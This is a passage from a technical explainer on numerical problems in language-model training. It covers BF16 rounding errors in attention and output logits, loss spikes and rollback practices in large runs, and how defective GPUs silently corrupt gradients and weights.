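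Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a later experiment in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*. They trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens using the newer FlashAttention-3. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient grew a thousandfold without producing any NaNs, and the run ended with a loss of 1.87. An otherwise identical run with attention in FP32 reached 1.67. The first model therefore gave the correct next token about 18 percent less probability than the second, measured as a geometric mean.

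Chen, Dong and colleagues froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens to measure how much of the gradient was numerical error. They recomputed the backward pass of attention in FP32 for only two of the 24 layers and kept the forward pass bit-for-bit identical. The median size of the gradient fell from 5,354 to 18, so nearly all of it had been numerical error.

Much of this error again entered through δ, but a different rounding step caused it. FlashAttention-3 saves an instruction by scaling the scores and subtracting the maximum in one rounded operation, so the largest score does not always become exactly zero. Developers identified this problem in 2024. FlashAttention-2 has a fix that is off by default, and FlashAttention-3 never received one. When Chen, Dong and colleagues separated the two operations, the explosion disappeared, but the median error in the query gradients on data from the failing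 run was still 219 percent of the correct gradient.

The remaining error comes from a sum that should be zero. A token's attention weights always add up to 1, so raising all its scores equally changes nothing, and the gradients of those scores add up to zero. This cancels whatever the keys have in common. Rounding the score gradients to BF16 leaves a small remainder $\rho$, and the error in the query gradient becomes

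$$\alpha \sum_j e_j (k_j - \mu_k) + \alpha \rho \mu_k$$

where $e_j$ is the rounding error for key $k_j$ and $\mu_k$ is the weighted average key. The last term grows with the keys themselves, however similar they are to one another.

An example with four keys shows how large the error in the query gradient can be. The exact score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0, which add up to zero. All four keys have 65,536 as their first entry, so the first entry of the query gradient should also be zero. But in BF16 the first score gradient rounds to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. With a scale of 1/8, the first entry of the query gradient is then 65,536 × (−3/1024) / 8 = −24.

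Restoring the zero sum by subtracting the remainder left after rounding reduced the median query-gradient error from 219 percent to 0.34 percent. The corrected run ended at the same loss as the run with FP32 attention, and each training step took only 4.7 percent longer.

The run in which Chen, Dong and colleagues only separated the two operations is more worrying for safety. It never exploded, and it finished with a loss of 1.679, close to the FP32 run's 1.665. But at 33.6 billion tokens, 99.6 percent of the attention rows in one layer put more than 99.9 percent of their weight on a single token, compared with none in the FP32 run. An operator who watched only the loss would have had little reason to suspect a fault. The researchers did not test whether the two models behaved differently.

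These runs differed only in how they computed attention, so the experiment shows that rounding errors can cause attention to concentrate, which answers part of 苏剑林's question. The concentration then makes the errors worse. The experiment used only one model and one random seed, but other common attention programs made similar errors on the same recorded data.

Qiu and Yao's repair did not work in this model. If the maximum score is 100 and the repair subtracts twice that, every weight is at most $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The weights then add up to far less than $10^{-10}$, and the released code replaces any total below $10^{-10}$ with $10^{-10}$. By 12.6 billion tokens, the outputs of some layers were unrelated to the correct ones, and the run stalled. Moonshot's Kimi K3 avoids errors in the stored output by keeping it in FP32 during training, but this does not prevent the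 leak from rounded score gradients.

Gradients can also explode for reasons other than rounding error. Chen, Dong and colleagues made smaller models of 102 million parameters unstable by raising the learning rate (the size of each update) fourfold. At the highest peak they checked, the gradient measured 4,914 in BF16 and 4,989 with the attention backward pass in FP32, so the instability was real and not a product of rounding. The size of the gradient alone could not have shown whether rounding was the cause.

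### When all the logits drift together

Rounding can break the same kind of cancellation in the output layer, which has one row of weights per token in the vocabulary and turns the model's last internal values into logits. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied runs that appear healthy for most of training, then deteriorate and never recover. They call these failures time-bomb spikes.

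They begin with the optimizer. The gradient for the output layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E} = (p - y)\,h^\top$$

where $E$ is the matrix of output weights, $p$ contains the predicted probabilities, $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and $h$ is the layer's input. Both $p$ and $y$ add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero across the vocabulary. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row of $E$ unchanged.

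Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, breaks this balance because it divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradients for three tokens are −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to zero. If their typical sizes are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, Adam turns them into −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1. Over many steps, this makes the average row drift, which shifts the average logit.

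In exact arithmetic this would be harmless. Adding the same number $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities and gradients stay the same, but in BF16 the gaps between neighboring values widen as the logits move away from zero. The table shows two logits that differ by 0.9, which should make one token about 2.5 times as likely as the other.

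| Exact logits | BF16 step | Stored logits | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.9 | 0.004 | 0 and 0.898 | 2.46 |
| 30 and 30.9 | 0.125 | 30 and 30.875 | 2.40 |
| 100 and 100.9 | 0.5 | 100 and 101 | 2.72 |
| 300 and 300.9 | 2 | 300 and 300 | 1 |

Near 300, rounding erases the difference between the two tokens' logits. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. Logits of 300.9 and 301.1 become 300 and 302, which raises the probability ratio from 1.2 to 7.4. Subtracting the largest logit before softmax does not help, because the logits have already been rounded.

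### Testing the effect of precision

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested this explanation by training models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal for models of this size. They varied only the precision of the output layer, comparing ordinary mixed precision with pure BF16, which also kept the layer's weights and optimizer state in BF16, and with FP32, which was used for everything in the layer.

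The table gives the number of runs that failed out of five, each with a different random seed. A dash marks a combination with no reported runs.

| Output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure BF16 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed precision | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |

At the highest learning rate, the pure BF16 runs failed first and the mixed-precision runs failed later, while the FP32 runs stayed stable. The logits grew in the FP32 runs too, so growth alone does not explain the failures. During training, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues recomputed the BF16 logits in FP32 from the same inputs. The difference between the two versions grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

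Rounding of the logits may not be the only numerical cause. When a model is very confident, ordinary software can round the gradient for the correct token to zero, which also stops the gradients from summing to zero. Correcting this error prevented all five mixed-precision failures for the length of the experiment, even though the logits kept growing. In pure BF16, the correction only delayed the failures.

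### Keeping the logits near zero

The most direct remedy is to compute the output layer in FP32, but this takes a lot of compute because the layer contains one of the largest matrix multiplications in the model. FP32 logits also take up twice as much memory as BF16 logits. Three methods that use less compute and memory keep the logits small enough for BF16.

Z-loss adds a penalty to the training loss:

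$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda (\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss. Adding $c$ to every logit adds $c$ to $\log Z$, so the shift now changes the total loss. With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.0001, the penalty is 0.01 when $\log Z$ is 10. When $\log Z$ is 300, the penalty is 9, which is several times the ordinary loss of a working model. Google introduced z-loss for its PaLM model, and it remains a common safeguard.

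Centering subtracts the average row of the output weights from every row after each update, which brings the average logit back to zero. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues propose a third method, training only the output layer with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and keeping Adam for the rest of the model. SGD with momentum averages recent gradients but does not rescale them individually, so the updates still add up to zero. Without Adam's rescaling, which helps the model learn rare tokens, the method needs a high momentum setting, and in pure BF16 it reached a noticeably worse loss than the other two.

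All three methods prevented the delayed failures in the 28-million-parameter models, in both mixed precision and pure BF16, and kept the rounding error in the logits small. This supports the idea that they work by limiting rounding error, but they also limit logit growth, so the two effects are hard to separate. The FP32 runs are better evidence because their logits grew without causing a failure.

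The evidence comes from small models under unusual conditions. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues studied models from 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but compared precisions only on the smallest. The delayed failures also appeared at 404 million parameters, while the 1.4-billion-parameter runs concerned brief spikes. In mixed precision, the usual choice for large models, the smallest models failed only at learning rates of 0.03 and above, whereas the learning rate in Qiu and Yao's GPT-2 run peaked at 0.001. Chen and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rates to produce in small models the kind of spikes seen in larger ones, and acknowledge that the results may not carry over.

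The main failing runs in all three studies also lacked weight decay, a common setting that continually shrinks the weights toward zero. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that weight decay delays these failures.

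## What are loss spikes, and how are they handled in large training runs?

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss that may fade within a few steps or ruin the run. The explosions that rounding errors caused in small models are extreme cases. Most spikes in large runs are milder, and operators often restart from a checkpoint without finding the cause.

### Counting spikes

The loss varies from step to step even in a healthy run, so a jump counts as a spike only if it is large compared with that variation. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, measures this with a robust z-score. It uses the same score in *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026):

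$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \; \text{MAD}_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the median loss over the most recent 1 percent of the run's length. $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the losses in that window and their running medians. The factor 1.4826 makes $\text{MAD}_t$ comparable to a standard deviation when the variation follows a bell curve. Any step with a score above 5 counts as a spike. Medians suit this purpose because a few extreme losses barely change them, whereas a spike would inflate a mean and standard deviation.

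In one example from *K2-Horizon*, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. Assuming a MAD of 0.008, the score is 0.18 / (1.4826 × 0.008), or about 15, which matches the team's figure. With that MAD, any loss above about 0.95 would count as a spike.

The score measures how unusual a loss is for that run, not how much harm the spike does. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model had more than 200 spikes, but the team had to go back further than the latest checkpoint only once.

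### Narrow and wide spikes

The duration of a loss spike usually predicts its harm better than its height does. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and have little effect, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores to near the level of random guessing.

The K2-V2 team rolled back its run only for wide spikes. Its monitor restarts the run if every loss in a window of recent steps is above one limit and the largest is above a second, higher limit. The first condition rules out restarts for a single bad step, and the second for a period in which the loss is only slightly raised.

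For the largest K2-Horizon model, the window was ten steps and the limits were 0.97 and 1.2. Such limits fit only one stage of training. When the team changed the training data, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, so ordinary steps would have exceeded the 0.97 limit.

### PaLM, K2-V2 and K2-Horizon

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, set the pattern for handling spikes. Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *COPUS*, report that its developers saw roughly 20 spikes. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that seemed to trigger it. But Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues note that the same data caused no spikes when the developers replayed it from other checkpoints.

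K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from December 2025, trained for 1.25 million steps, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40 percent. K2-Horizon, a family of six models from November 2026, has the more detailed record. Its flagship has 375 billion parameters and trained in two phases with different data. In the table, an episode starts with a spike and lasts until the score stays below 2 for three steps. "Kept" episodes are part of the final model's training history, while "discarded" ones happened on stretches of training that the team later abandoned. A rollback goes back more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints.

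| Run | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

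The 7B model had far more spikes than the 32B, so model size alone does not explain these numbers. Most of the flagship's spikes were brief, and half of those kept from phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. But the largest of them reached a score of about 950. The flagship's largest rollback discarded about 140 billion tokens of training.

Spikes also continued later into training than in K2-V2. In the 32B model, the closest counterpart to K2-V2, only 52 percent came in the first 40 percent of the run. The team suspects this happened because it held the learning rate at its peak throughout pre-training in every K2-Horizon model except the smallest. In the smallest, where the rate declined, 91 percent of the spikes came early. This fits the explanation, but that model also differed in size and training length.

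The gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient, gave little warning of spikes. In the flagship, a rise of one standard deviation in its logarithm over the preceding ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike in both phases. Rises between 11 and 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect on the odds. The team does not count even the late rise as a warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

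### When restarting does not help

The K2-Horizon team usually responded to loss spikes by restarting from the latest checkpoint. In phase 1 of the flagship run, this failed repeatedly. Near step 199,555, the loss rose from its normal level of about 0.9 to around 18, and the team restarted from step 199,500. Across ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next four steps. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem.

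The team deliberately gave the monitor no limit on such repeats, so that repeated failures at one step would alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

Other developers try to avoid losing so much work. The Ling developers skip the update when they detect a spike and mix the skipped data into later batches. If the spike continues, they lower the learning rate. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on a small model, training resumed successfully from the averaged weights of three checkpoints saved before a collapse. A permanently lower learning rate can prevent spikes, but according to *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), it slows training and leaves a higher final loss.

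### What causes spikes?

One explanation is that the loss surface becomes too sharp for the learning rate. If the loss is shaped like a valley with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, so the model overshoots the bottom but still gets closer. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, so each step lands further away. If the valley gets sharper as the loss falls, training can become unstable without any change in the learning rate.

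Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, argue that sharpness is not enough to explain spikes. They minimized $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, whose curvature is the same everywhere. Plain gradient descent converged smoothly, but Adam's loss fell and then spiked, even at learning rates well below the limit for gradient descent. They blame a lag in the average that Adam uses to scale its updates:

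$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_2) g_t^2$$

Here $g_t$ is the current gradient, and Adam divides each update by the square root of $v_t$. Suppose a gradient has stayed at 1 for a long time and suddenly jumps to 10. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v_t$ rises only from 1 to 1.099, so the update, ignoring momentum, is about 9.5 times its usual size. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $v_t$ rises to 5.95 and the update is about 4 times as large as usual.

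The lag also works in the other direction. As training succeeds and gradients shrink, $v_t$ decays and the effective step grows until it crosses the stability limit. In one experiment on $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, $v_t$ kept falling for about 60 steps after that point, even though the gradients were already rising. Bai and colleagues also trained a 187-million-parameter language model and found that lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes less frequent. Sakip and colleagues saw spikes after increasing the batch size. They attribute these to the same lag, because their software raised the learning rate immediately while $v_t$ still reflected the old gradients.

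This is good evidence that the lag can cause spikes, but it does not rule out sharpness as a cause. Bai and colleagues proved their result only in one dimension, and they expect both mechanisms to interact in large models. All the K2-Horizon models used a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, and the flagship still had hundreds of spikes.

The two explanations also share a measure of danger, which is the curvature in the direction the model is moving. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that a small transformer could train with its largest curvatures 5 to 14 percent above the limit, as long as the curvature along the actual step stayed at the limit. A version of this measure from Bai and colleagues matched all seven spikes in a 10-million-parameter model, but it uses the value from the following step, so it identifies a spike as it begins and does not forecast it.

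Particular data can trigger a spike, but the evidence suggests that data is not the whole cause. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues examined the worst prediction during a spike in a 162-million-parameter model. The text ended in "Command" and the next token was "ery", as in "Commandery". The model assigned nearly all the probability to "ible" instead, which gave a loss of 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Ignoring the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well. Skipping whole batches and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spike.

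In the same study, adding learnable scale factors to the normalization layers greatly reduced these brief spikes in all five pairs of runs, with the random seeds and other settings unchanged. Both versions trained in BF16, so ordinary BF16 rounding was not enough to cause the spikes. The evidence that finite precision is a cause is much stronger for the delayed failures that follow logit drift, because those failures disappeared when the output layer ran in FP32.

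Hardware is the hardest cause to recognize from the loss alone. In *LLM-PRISM*, simulated chip defects produced jumps that faded like other narrow spikes, and ByteDance has reported real spikes caused by hardware. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* also says infrastructure problems often lead to spikes, but its experiments reproduced the instability in small models and did not test faulty machines.

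Replaying a spike with one thing changed can help to separate the causes.

| Change only | If the spike disappears, it probably depended on |
|---|---|
| the machines | a hardware fault |
| the batch of data | that data |
| the starting checkpoint | the state of the weights or optimizer |
| the number format | rounding |
| $\beta_2$ | lag in the optimizer |

A spike can depend on several of these at once. It can also disappear by chance after a restart, because the restarted run may round differently. The PaLM replays point to the model's state, since the same data was harmless from other checkpoints. The K2-Horizon restarts suggest a combination of data and model state. If they all used the same data in the same order, the repeated spikes at almost the same step point to a trigger in the data, while the success of the deeper rollback points to the model's state. A one-off hardware error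 is unlikely to have caused five spikes at nearly the same step, though a permanently defective chip could have if every restart used it.

### What a spike leaves behind

Restarting removes a spike from the final model's history, but operators continue training through many spikes. The finished K2-Horizon flagship model went through 154 of them in pre-training. It is mostly unknown whether they left any lasting change.

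The most direct measurement comes from *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes two models trained on text and biological data. Its developers compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. The loss on held-out data was essentially the same in both and kept improving afterward. After each of these spikes, the loss had recovered within a small number of steps without intervention.

Wide spikes can do lasting harm. The K2-V2 team rolled them back because they sometimes reduced performance on later tasks. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports that the loss in its chemistry models never recovered from some spikes. Immediately after these spikes, the largest eigenvalues of the feedforward layers' weight matrices went from varied to nearly uniform. The developers prevented these failures by changing where the model normalizes its values and lowering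 $\beta_2$.

A normal loss is weak evidence that nothing has changed. During a later stage of training, the 3.7B K2-Horizon model's scores fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 15 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but the training loss showed no spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested.

None of these comparisons measured refusals, honesty or other behavior relevant to safety. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a change in how a model treats dangerous requests might barely affect it. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM360 K2*, released checkpoints of an earlier 65-billion-parameter model from just after two large spikes, which would allow some tests of these behaviors.

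Two branches of the same run would give a cleaner comparison. At step 84,114 of the K2-Horizon flagship's first phase, the loss began to rise from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team restarted from step 82,001, and the new branch passed the same steps without a spike. Researchers could give models from two such branches identical safety training and compare what they refuse. They would also need pairs of branches without spikes, to see how much refusals differ between healthy runs.

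## What does a defective chip do to a training run, and how often does it happen?

A defective chip usually computes correctly but occasionally returns a wrong number. The effect of that error may fade within a few training steps or permanently change the weights. Operators of very large clusters have reported such a fault roughly every one to two weeks. In the largest published record, most incidents caused no visible failure in the training run.

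### What a flipped bit does to a number

The simplest hardware error is a flipped bit, a 0 that becomes a 1 or the reverse. In BF16, flipping the lowest mantissa bit of 1.0 gives 1.0078. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 1.0 into Inf, 1.5 into NaN, and 2.0 into zero.

Xia and colleagues give a general rule for exponent bits. If $v$ is the old value, $v'$ the new one and both are finite, flipping exponent bit $j$ changes the size of the number by the factor

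$$\frac{|v'|}{|v|} = \begin{cases} 2^{2^j} & \text{if the bit was 0} \\ 2^{-2^j} & \text{if the bit was 1} \end{cases}$$

where $j$ runs from 0 for the lowest exponent bit to 7 for the highest. The table applies the rule to 0.5, a typical size for an activation, and to $2^{-20}$, or about 0.00000095, a plausible size for a gradient.

| Exponent bit flipped | 0.5 becomes | 0.00000095 becomes |
|---|---|---|
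| 0 | 1 | 0.00000048 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.000015 |
| 4 | 0.0000076 | 0.0625 |
| 7 | $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{32}$ |

Flipping bit 4 shrinks the activation almost to zero but multiplies the gradient by 65,536. Small numbers have more zeros in their exponent field, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. Shrinking one term in a long sum seldom matters, but an enlarged term can outweigh all the others.

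A real defect can flip more than one bit at a time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a data-center GPU down to its logic gates. Some of the errors it catalogs flip several bits at once, and some line up with the groups of threads a GPU runs together. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe similar patterns on defective GPUs at ByteDance. One GPU's matrix unit produced errors at regular intervals across a 768-by-2,048 matrix, mostly in groups of four neighbors. On another GPU, they repeated a single matrix multiplication 920,000 times. The correct value of one entry was $-8.58 \times 10^{20}$, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or Inf.

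### From a wrong number to wrong weights

An error in the forward pass changes the activations for part of one batch, and the backward pass then computes gradients from them. Normalization layers limit the damage by rescaling oversized values. In the backward pass, an error in a weight's gradient affects only that weight's update, but an error in the gradient that one layer passes back to the layer before it can spread to every earlier layer.

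Averaging over 1,000 workers then divides a finite error by 1,000, which helps little if the error is $10^{20}$. Next comes gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that shrinks the whole gradient $g$ whenever its norm exceeds a limit $\tau$, usually 1:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{\tau}{\lVert g \rVert} \, g$$

Suppose the correct gradient has a norm of 2 and a fault changes one entry to a million. Clipping the gradient to a norm of 1 divides every entry by about a million. The wrong entry becomes 1 and the rest of the gradient shrinks to a norm of about 0.000002, so the update loses nearly everything the other chips computed.

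Adam limits the immediate damage from a corrupted gradient but makes it last longer. Suppose a weight's gradient is usually 0.001, and a fault changes it to 1 for one step. With common settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$ for the average of past gradients and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ for the average of their squares), that step moves the weight by about three times the learning rate, while an ordinary step moves it by at most about one learning rate. The total movement grows to about 30 times the learning rate as the average of past gradients fades. The average of the squares stays too high for thousands of steps, so normal gradients at first move the weight about 30 times less than before.

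Larger errors can break gradient clipping. To compute the norm, the program squares every gradient entry, and the square of any entry with magnitude above about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ overflows in FP32. The norm is then infinite, and dividing by it turns every finite entry into zero. Altenbernd and Wiesner point out that in a distributed run, one faulty chip could discard the work of thousands of others. The optimizer still updates the weights, but using only what it has stored from earlier gradients.

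Gradient clipping is still worth using. When Altenbernd and Wiesner turned it off, a single corrupted gradient made Adam's average of squared gradients infinite, which reduced the updates to zero and stalled training.

### Training on real faulty machines

Ma and colleagues used 15 faulty machines, some of which had passed the cloud provider's tests at first and failed only after use in training. The researchers trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one at the same time, using software that fixed the order of every operation. All the healthy machines produced identical bits, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

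To measure the errors, the researchers compared the two machines' outputs after every attention and feedforward block, then overwrote the faulty machine's result with the correct one. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9 percent of the values in the attention blocks' forward pass were wrong, compared with fewer than one in a hundred trillion on the mildest. The errors often came in bursts, and some wrong values were off by more than a hundred times the correct value.

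The test itself probably reduced the number of errors. One machine made errors only occasionally under these constant comparisons, but made them at every step in an experiment that compared results less often. Ma and colleagues suspect that frequent comparisons left the chips less busy, which triggered the defect less often.

Over a whole training step, the errors were small compared with the correct gradient, at most 5.1 percent of its size even on the worst machine.

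The researchers then let the errors accumulate while they trained a model from scratch. The loss on every faulty machine nearly matched the loss on the healthy one, but the weights moved steadily away from the healthy model's. One machine made no errors until step 450, and then its model diverged quickly too. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the fault mainly triggers the drift, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines its speed. If so, a harmless difference in rounding could presumably start a similar drift, and the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how much damage a fault has done.

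Ma and colleagues got a clearer view of the consequences by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the model from the healthy machine got 90.8 percent right, and nearly all the models from faulty machines came within about one point of that. For most machines, the defect changed the model no more than reshuffling the training data did. The models that differed at all from the healthy machine's model disagreed with it on about 5 or 6 percent of the questions, while a second model trained on healthy hardware, with the same data in a different order, disagreed with it on 6.7 percent.

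The exception was a machine called Node 6, which had a loss spike near the end of fine-tuning and produced a model that scored zero on CosmosQA. Several other faulty machines had spikes in the middle of fine-tuning and recovered. Guessing would have scored above zero, so the Node 6 model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. On a mathematics test, a model from the same machine scored 36.9 percent, almost the same as the healthy machine's 37.2 percent. The damage therefore depended on the task and on whether enough training remained for the model to recover.

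These experiments were short, and each model ran entirely on one machine. Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes when training from scratch, but they caution that longer runs or larger models might have produced some.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Faulty machines are rare, and researchers cannot choose when or where their errors occur. Several groups have therefore added errors to healthy computations.

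Altenbernd and Wiesner flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while a GPU trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters in BF16. They first tested each bit on the smallest model for 1,000 steps, injecting a fault in about one step in ten. Flipping the sign, a mantissa bit or one of the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the final loss. Flipping one of the next two exponent bits raised the loss, and flipping one of the top three produced NaN.

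The effect also depended on whether the fault occurred in the forward or backward pass. Faults in the forward pass caused at most brief spikes in the training loss, even when they pushed attention scores as high as $3 \times 10^{20}$. Faults in the backward pass caused nearly all the lasting increases in the loss, and could raise the gradient norm from about 2 to $10^{19}$ or to infinity.

Altenbernd and Wiesner then varied how often a harmful fault occurred. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 both without faults and with one fault every thousand steps. It was 4.33 with one fault every hundred steps, 4.77 with one every ten steps and 7.38 with one every step.

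Longer runs of 10,000 steps had a fault every 100 steps on average, each lasting between one and five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Altenbernd and Wiesner left out the top two exponent bits to keep NaN values rare, but they chose the most damaging locations and a fault rate far above those reported in practice, so these stress-test figures don't predict the effect of faults on ordinary training runs.

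*LLM-PRISM* covers permanent defects, which stay in one place on one chip and can corrupt a run from when they appear until it ends. It simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and replayed such patterns in 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models, with one simulated faulty GPU among 16.

The outcome measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A run counted as unchanged if its final perplexity was within 1 percent of the fault-free value, since runs without faults also vary by up to that much. The table gives the percentages for the smaller model.

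| Format | Unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72 | 11 | 17 |
| BF16 | 67 | 6 | 27 |
| FP8 | 58 | 0.5 | 42 |

*LLM-PRISM* attributes the crashes in BF16 and FP8 to their narrower range, but BF16 has a far wider range than FP16, so this cannot explain the BF16 crashes. A more likely explanation is that a bit flip can produce a much larger number in BF16. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768 in FP16, which can be added to an FP32 sum without overflow. In BF16, the same flip gives $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, and adding two such numbers overflows even in FP32.

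Defects active in at most 1 percent of steps made no measurable difference to perplexity. Damage appeared at rates of 5 percent and above, and was worse when the defect began early in training. Even a defect active at every step usually did little harm. In FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5 percent of runs reached 192 or more.

Some models with a normal-looking loss scored lower on two tests: filling in missing words in children's books and working out what a pronoun refers to. Models whose loss had spiked and recovered also scored lower. The first result is the best evidence so far that a defect can reduce ability without visibly changing the loss. It should be interpreted cautiously, though, because Ma and colleagues found that changing the order of the data can also alter many of a model's answers.

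Xia and colleagues tested which errors fade and which last by corrupting the output of one component at a time in two models of about 130 million parameters. They recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end.

In the forward pass, errors in attention's value vectors or in the feedforward layers caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest lasting increase. Queries and keys affect only the attention weights, which softmax keeps between 0 and 1 however wrong the scores are. The output is therefore still an average of ordinary values and looks normal in size, but the model is learning from the wrong tokens. In the backward pass, most errors did similar harm regardless of the component.

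Faults may change many of a model's predictions while barely changing its loss. Xia and colleagues tested this in two larger models, with 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters, by corrupting ten numbers at a time about once per training step, 813 times in total. In the larger model, the final loss rose by only 0.017, but the most likely next token changed in 5.8 percent of positions. Ordinary variation probably explains less than one percentage point of that, because a run with their protection system, TrainSDC, differed from the fault-free run in only 0.9 percent of positions. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, training broke down completely in both models.

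### Does the loss reveal the damage?

The controlled studies give quite different answers.

| Source of errors | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| 15 real faulty machines, training from scratch | nearly identical to the healthy machine on all 15 |
| The same machines, fine-tuning on CosmosQA | spikes on a few machines, and one ruined model |
| Flipped bits in matrix multiplications | lasting rise almost only from high exponent bits in the backward pass |
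| Simulated permanent defects | perplexity changed by over 1 percent, or a crash, in 24 to 43 percent of runs |
| Corrupted queries and keys | small at first, but the largest lasting rise of any forward error |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size and frequency of the errors. The injection studies had to produce visible effects within a short run, so they used large errors, frequent errors or both. The real faulty machines disturbed the gradient by 5 percent at most. The studies also count damage differently. A rise of 0.017 in the loss increases perplexity by 1.7 percent, which *LLM-PRISM* would count as a change, but the rise would be hard to see on a graph of the training loss.

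All these studies also had a fault-free run that was otherwise identical to the faulty one. Operators don't have one, so an operator who sees a final loss of 3.61 can't tell that it should have been 3.50.

A training run's loss doesn't reliably show whether a chip is defective. At ByteDance, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026, *SDCs in the Wild*) changed a tenth of the numbers in a training run by 1 or 10 percent. The loss initially differed by less than 5 percent from that of an unmodified run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. In another test, moving a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did.

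### What defective GPUs look like in production

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 confirmed defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Engineers had found ten by running real training workloads as a test, and the other 13 because those GPUs had disrupted training jobs. The sample therefore leaves out any GPU whose errors nobody noticed.

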